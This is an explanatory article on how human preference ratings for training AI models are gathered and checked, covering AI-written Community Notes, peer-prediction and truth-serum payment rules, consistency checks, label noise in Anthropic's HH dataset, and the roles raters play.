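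### Training AI on contributors' ratings

Community Notes ratings have recently become training data. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed "reinforcement learning from community feedback". Software would simulate how contributors with different viewpoints might rate a draft note, and the model would be rewarded more for drafts likely to appeal across viewpoints. Ordinary RLHF, by contrast, might reward a draft that pleased only the majority.

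X's team has since further trained a version of its Grok model on Community Notes data so that it writes notes people are likely to find helpful. AI programs have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but human contributors still decide which notes appear. Like people, each program must earn the right to publish, first by passing automated checks on 50 notes. After that, its daily limit depends on how contributors rate its notes.

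An AI writer's "hit rate" is the share of its notes that people found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can publish 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can publish 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on a similar measure. The higher standard for AI writers saves raters' time, because a program could otherwise send them huge numbers of mediocre notes.

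Miller and colleagues report that over four weeks in June 2026, X's own AI writer proposed 41% of all notes and produced 52% of those that became "helpful", while using only 22% of the ratings. The specially trained model doesn't account for all of this, because the system also uses an ordinary version of Grok, skips posts that seem unlikely to get a helpful note, rejects weak drafts and deletes notes that are performing badly.

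Contributors can also help write some of these notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes "Collaborative Notes", in which an experienced contributor asks an AI for a draft, others rate it and suggest changes, and the AI can then revise it. A written suggestion such as "the second source is out of date" gives the AI much more information than a vote.

The system trains its AI writer to produce notes that contributors rate as helpful and measures its performance by how many they rate as helpful. Approval from people who usually disagree is harder to win than a thumbs-up from someone who enjoys flattery, but people on both sides can still approve a balanced-sounding note that is wrong. The vaccine study that found 97% accuracy came out in 2024, before AI writers joined, so it doesn't show how accurate AI-written notes are.

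## Checking raters who may legitimately disagree

When a preference pair has no correct answer, a vendor can show it to several raters and reward those who agree, much as Community Notes rewards contributors who anticipate a note's final result. This works badly if honest people disagree, so economists and computer scientists have looked for payment rules that don't penalize unusual opinions. Other researchers have compared each rater's answers with one another or cleaned the data after collecting it.

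### Why paying for agreement invites lying

Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A and 30% prefer B, and the company pays a rater $1 whenever their vote matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. An honest rater who prefers B earns 30 cents on average but could earn 70 cents by voting for A. If the whole minority does this, the company records a unanimous vote for A. Agreement between raters rises from 58% to 100%, which looks like an improvement in quality even though the data no longer show that 30% of raters prefer B.

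This temptation depends on what raters know about each other. A rater who starts out thinking that every possible split of preferences is equally likely should treat their own taste as evidence of what others prefer. If they prefer B, then by Bayes' rule they should expect two-thirds of the others to prefer B too, so an honest answer is more likely to match another rater's. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proves more generally that if each honest comparison is more likely than not to match a colleague's, whatever else the rater knows, then paying for agreement makes honest reporting the best choice.

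That condition fails for anyone who knows they are in the minority. Raters who have spent months on a project, talked to colleagues and had votes rejected will often know whether they are.

### Paying for informative votes

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The company treats each rater's vote as a forecast of a colleague's vote and pays the rater according to how accurate the forecast is.

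Suppose raters initially expect about a quarter of people to prefer B. A rater who prefers B takes that as a clue and raises the estimate to 40%, while a rater who prefers A lowers it to 20%. The company knows this, so it reads a vote for B as a 40% forecast that the colleague will choose B, and a vote for A as a 20% forecast. It then pays, in dollars,

$$\text{pay} = 1 - (v - q)^2$$

where q is the forecast and v is 1 if the colleague votes for B and 0 otherwise. If colleagues are honest, the average payments are:

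| Rater's real preference | Pay for voting A | Pay for voting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 cents | 80 cents |
| B | 72 cents | 76 cents |

A rater who prefers B now earns more by saying so, even though they expect most colleagues to disagree. If pay depended only on agreement, the same rater would expect to earn 40 cents for answering honestly and 60 cents for lying.

The four-cent advantage is small, and it disappears if raters learn too much about each other's preferences. A rater who is certain that 30% of colleagues prefer B expects 78 cents from either vote, whichever response they prefer. The company also has to know in advance what raters believe, which is hard when nobody has seen the pair of responses before.

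The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this second problem by asking raters for their beliefs. Each rater votes and also predicts how everyone else will vote. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for a vote as

$$\text{score} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share of votes}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}\right)$$

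An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 70% of raters vote for A and 30% for B, and they predicted B's share at 20% or 40% depending on their own taste, as before. The geometric mean of these predictions is about 25%. B's actual share of 30% is higher, so each vote for B scores +0.20. Each vote for A scores −0.05, because A's 70% is below the predicted 73%. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

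Before the results are in, every rater has a reason to think their own opinion will be surprisingly common. Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) reports Prelec's observation that people who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it. A person who likes B therefore thinks others have underestimated how many people like B.

The proof assumes that raters start from the same beliefs, update them correctly and expect everyone else to be honest. It also needs a very large number of raters on each question, although a later version works with small groups. Many preference datasets have one vote per pair, so a developer would have to pay for predictions and far more votes. The predictions could be useful in themselves if the developer wants to know what people think their community would accept.

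### When everyone gives the same empty answer

Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the peer prediction rule, meaning that no rater gains by deviating while the others are honest. Another equilibrium is for everybody to vote for A without reading. Each rater then earns 96 cents for a vote that contains no information, more than any honest rater in the table earns, and anyone who votes for B instead earns only 84 cents.

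People do find these equilibria. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the first test of peer prediction, in which Gao and colleagues (2014) had MTurk workers play a simple version repeatedly. The researchers explained how the payments worked and showed workers what they could earn. Workers soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more. People with no financial reason to be honest told the truth more often. Coordination is easier in a small game with displayed payoffs than across thousands of different pairs, but raters on a long project have much more time to learn.

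*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a payment rule that compares raters across several tasks, so that they gain nothing by agreeing without judging the pairs. Two raters judge one pair in common, and each also judges a pair that the other doesn't see. A rater earns $1 if their votes on the common pair match, and loses $1 if their votes on the two separate pairs match. Two people who always click "left" agree on everything, so the penalty cancels the bonus. Dasgupta and Ghosh also wanted to reward effort, since raters form most of these judgments only because they are paid to.

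Suppose every pair splits raters 70 to 30, and the more popular response is equally likely to appear on the left or the right:

| What all the raters do | Votes match on the common pair | Votes match on separate pairs | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always click left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Read and vote honestly | 58% | 50% | 8 cents |
| Always pick the longer response | 100% | 50% | 50 cents |

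(The last row assumes that the longer response also appears equally often on each side.) Lazy raters who ignore the pair now earn nothing, but raters who share a shortcut earn six times as much as honest raters. Dasgupta and Ghosh's model leaves out such shortcuts because a rater in it can learn nothing about a task except their own judgment of it. The rule also doesn't protect raters who know they are in the minority. A rater who can tell which response is popular expects to gain 20 cents by choosing it and to lose 20 cents by honestly choosing the other.

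Preference pairs break another assumption of the earlier multi-task rules, that all tasks look alike before anyone does them. People who prefer A to B and B to C probably prefer A to C, so the comparisons are related. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) uses this relationship. If A is better than B, then C should beat B more often than it beats A, so other raters' votes on C are evidence about A and B. The proposed payment combines three raters' reports into a bonus and a penalty. Under the paper's assumptions, no other equilibrium pays raters more than honesty does. The researchers tested the payment on several kinds of data, including people's rankings of sushi.

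These rules also fit poorly with the bonuses that companies like to pay. Most of the proofs show that honesty gives the highest average score, but a rater who gets a bonus for passing a threshold cares about the chance of passing. A lie that lowers the average but makes the score more variable could help a rater who would otherwise just miss the threshold. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, ask for a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible threshold as lying does. They found that no existing rule naturally provides this guarantee without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when there are two possible answers. The simple agreement rule also provides it, but only for raters who expect to be in the majority.

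### Asking the same rater twice

A self-consistency check doesn't rely on other people's opinions. Liu and colleagues propose mixing a random sample of the pairs a rater has already judged back into the rater's queue and comparing the two answers for each pair. A rater with unusual taste should pass as easily as anyone else.

If η is again the share of pairs that get real attention, and δ/2 is the chance that an attentive rater changes their mind, the two answers match with probability

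$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + \eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

The usual alternative is for an expert to judge the pair and see whether the rater agrees. The formula for that is the one for golden questions, except that c becomes an average over ordinary pairs:

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + \eta\,\bar{c}}{2}, \qquad \bar{c} = \text{average of } 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

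Here p is the probability that an attentive rater chooses A, and p_e is the probability that the expert does. If both are 0.7 on every pair, the average is only 0.16. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time and a half-careful one 54%, so the company would need about 1,700 expert judgments to tell them apart with 95% reliability. If careful raters contradict themselves on 5% of repeated pairs, δ is 0.1. The careful rater then matches their own earlier answer 95% of the time and the half-careful one 72.5%, so about 25 repeats are enough to tell them apart.

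Real datasets contain some clearer pairs, which makes the expert's job easier. Liu and colleagues estimated how many checks an ideal test would need on four datasets. Three of them required 100 to 500 checks per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level, while the fourth required far fewer because most preferences were obvious. A rater who produces 1,000 votes a week would therefore need a few hundred expert checks each week. A company that can afford this might as well have the experts do the rating, although their work would need checking too.

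Self-consistency does better when 1−δ is at least as large as the average c̄, meaning that careful people agree with themselves at least as reliably as they agree with the expert. This is likely on close pairs. Even if careful raters contradicted themselves 12% of the time, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did when they judged pairs in two different ways, 1−δ would be 0.76, far above 0.16. Repeats offer little advantage over golden questions with near-certain answers, which have a much higher c̄, but they work on the ordinary, debatable pairs that make up most of the job.

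Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with each repeat coming 20 or more items after the original or, better, in a different session. If five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

The check has a serious weakness in that it measures consistency rather than honesty. It catches people who guess at random, but it misses a rater who always picks the longer response and a saboteur who always picks the worse one, because neither contradicts themselves. Someone who pastes both responses into a chatbot will usually get the same verdict twice. A person who always clicks "left" also gets a perfect score if the company repeats each pair in the same order, but swapping the order catches them.

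Paying raters for consistency could reward simple rules over careful thought. A rater who thinks hard about a close pair may reach a different conclusion next week, while one who always chooses the longer response will give the same answer each time. Golden questions, which have known right answers, catch raters who deliberately answer wrongly. They also catch those who rely on length, if the shorter response is sometimes right. A company would do well to use both consistency checks and golden questions.

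### The 18.6% figure

Researchers have also tried removing inconsistent raters from existing datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

The data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people from Prolific each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). No prompt appeared twice and only a few closely resembled each other, so Ghafouri and colleagues could not use a simple repeat test. Instead, they grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how the person rated.

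They then simulated a small rating project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and counting the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

Seventeen of 150 is 11.3%, not the headline 18.6%. Adding the two sets of changes gives 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the headline figure but combines the effect of removing inconsistent raters with the effect of removing consistent ones, so 11.3% looks like the better estimate of what filtering did. That estimate is also specific to this dataset. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, drawing 64% from the middle three of eleven harm levels, and a small change in average opinion can easily flip a borderline verdict.

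These raters may also not have been inconsistent. A question about where a chief executive went to college and a request for schoolchildren's names and grades could both count as privacy. A rater who scores the first at 5 and the second at 70 is paying attention to the difference, but their scores then vary more within the theme. Someone who rates all privacy questions as equally harmful looks more consistent. Filtering might therefore keep raters who judge by topic and drop those who judge by detail, which could partly explain why the consistent half gave higher harm scores.

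Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher harm scores, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted which raters were inconsistent. A developer who filters out inconsistent raters could therefore shift the pool's opinions while barely changing its demographic make-up, so a demographic check could miss the shift. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether filtering produces a better reward model is an open question.

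### Unreliable labels in Anthropic's data

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared each human vote in HH, the dataset Anthropic collected for its helpful and harmless assistant, with the verdicts of eight highly ranked reward models. All eight disagreed with the human rater on 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed with the rater on another 18.7%. Together, these pairs are the "over 25%" of the dataset that Yeh and colleagues consider unreliable.

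A person who disagrees with eight reward models may still be right, since the models may share the same biases. Yeh and colleagues therefore drew 160 pairs of responses from across the range of agreement and had three people judge each pair and explain their reasoning. Unlike the original raters, these people could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

Some of the original votes were plainly mistakes. When one user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, the rater preferred a response suggesting that the user ask the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. When all eight models and most of the new judges rejected an original vote, it was a clear error like this 64% of the time. The eight models unanimously opposed only 7.1% of votes, so clear errors of this kind make up no more than about 5% of the whole dataset.

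Most of the other problems had little to do with careless raters. The new judges usually disagreed with one another because the question was a matter of taste, because they valued different qualities, or because some were stricter than others. In the harmlessness part of the dataset, both responses were often bad, but the original raters had to choose one anyway. A "both are bad" button would have made those votes meaningful, which better pay or closer supervision could not have done.

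Yeh and colleagues cleaned the data according to these causes:

- They reversed the vote if all eight models opposed it.
- They removed harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the vote, because both responses were often bad.
- They kept the pairs that seemed to reflect differences in taste.

They then trained one model on the cleaned data and one on the original. GPT-4o rated the first model's responses as good or better on 77 of 100 prompts. This is encouraging, but counting ties raises the figure, and GPT-4o may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward models that guided the cleaning. Accuracy in predicting votes also rose from 72% to 83% with the cleaned data, but each model was tested on its own version of the test set, and removing awkward cases makes any test easier.

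### Preferences that depend on the question

Some careful, honest votes still depend on how the company words the question. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of closely related prompts in *PluriHarms*. In three of the pairs, both prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words, yet 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between them. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing automatic shutdown.

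They also looked at 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57% involved content, such as a greeting, that gave the rater nothing to have a preference about. In 32%, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, based on whichever consideration came to mind. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. These percentages apply only to cases already selected for inconsistency, and the classification was the researchers' own interpretation.

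In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold their choices. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of chatbot responses and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. They did not report the switch 91% of the time, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. Many wrote confident reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. These explanations were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write.

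This result weakens the case for treating written explanations as proof of a considered judgment, but it does not mean that 91% of votes are arbitrary. The switch came after the vote, and people may have trusted the page or not wanted to make a fuss. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switch, and some wrote reasons that fitted their original choice. Like Tetlock's experiments, the result suggests that companies should ask for reasons before the rater chooses.

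Wu also measured how much damage wrong votes do by reversing a random share of the votes in the HH dataset and training reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of votes halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses in a small model, and reversing about 33% did so in a larger one. The usual measure of quality is accuracy, or how often the reward model picks the response that people chose. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the votes, so a developer who watches only accuracy could miss the problem. Errors on close pairs, where raters' choices are least stable, did much more harm than errors on clear ones.

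### Stand-ins, witnesses and a represented public

The raters' role determines whether their disagreement is an error. Coyne argues that developers should decide on that role before they choose, instruct or check raters. The witness role has two rows in the table because he treats evidence about facts differently from evidence about community opinion.

| Role | A question that suits it | Should raters agree? | How to count the votes |
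|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the designers | Which response best fits company policy? | Yes, with the designers | One verdict per pair |
| Witness to facts | Is this true, given what you know? | Yes, if they are competent | One verdict per pair |
| Witness to community opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Not necessarily | Keep the percentages |
| Represented public | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not necessarily | A question of fairness, with majority rule as one option |

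Each role calls for a different kind of accountability. Raters who stand in for the designers should answer to them. Conforming to a known audience is a defect in most of the laboratory experiments, but here it is what the designers want. The main risk is that a vendor's reviewer interprets the policy differently, so the designers should write the golden questions themselves.

Raters who judge questions of fact should be accountable for their method and competence. The company can verify their qualifications, ask for sources and compare their ratings with those of other experts. But it shouldn't reveal which answer it hopes for. If a doctor marks a dosage as safe because the client seems to like that response, the rating is little evidence that the dosage is safe.

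Raters who give evidence about community opinion need lighter accountability. A company can reasonably demand that they are who they say they are, that they read the responses and that they don't vote at random. Self-consistency checks and a few very clear golden questions can test this. Removing people because they disagree with the designers or the majority would exclude opinions the company is trying to measure. If the company can afford enough raters, the truth serum suits this role best in principle, because it can reward a minority opinion.

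When raters represent a public, much of the accountability has to fall on the developer. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature, whose authority comes from random or representative selection and from the developer's agreement to be bound by its decisions. Its members still have to read what they vote on, but the developer would have to explain to them, and to the public they represent, how it selected them, how it counted their votes and when it overruled them. Without that explanation, nobody could tell whether the raters had any authority.

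Developers often mix the roles. Coyne classes InstructGPT's raters as stand-ins, since OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But the researchers also asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech affecting different groups, which suggests they wanted witnesses. Anthropic's freer approach treated raters as witnesses, but its researchers also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel. Instructions that ask only for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers leave raters to guess whose standard applies. Some will apply the company's standard and others their own, and Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters agree so little.

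The most troubling combination occurs when a company claims to follow the public's judgment but screens out raters who disagree with its staff. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because the company appears to share the blame for what the model does while keeping control of it. He considers it incoherent to treat raters as both representatives of the public and stand-ins for the designers, since a group can't have independent authority if the designers choose its members for agreeing with them. Other combinations can work. A jury, for instance, has authority partly because its members are chosen at random and partly because it tends to get the facts right. Coyne advises splitting the work, so a developer might have specialists judge whether a medical answer is accurate and a representative sample judge whether its tone is acceptable.
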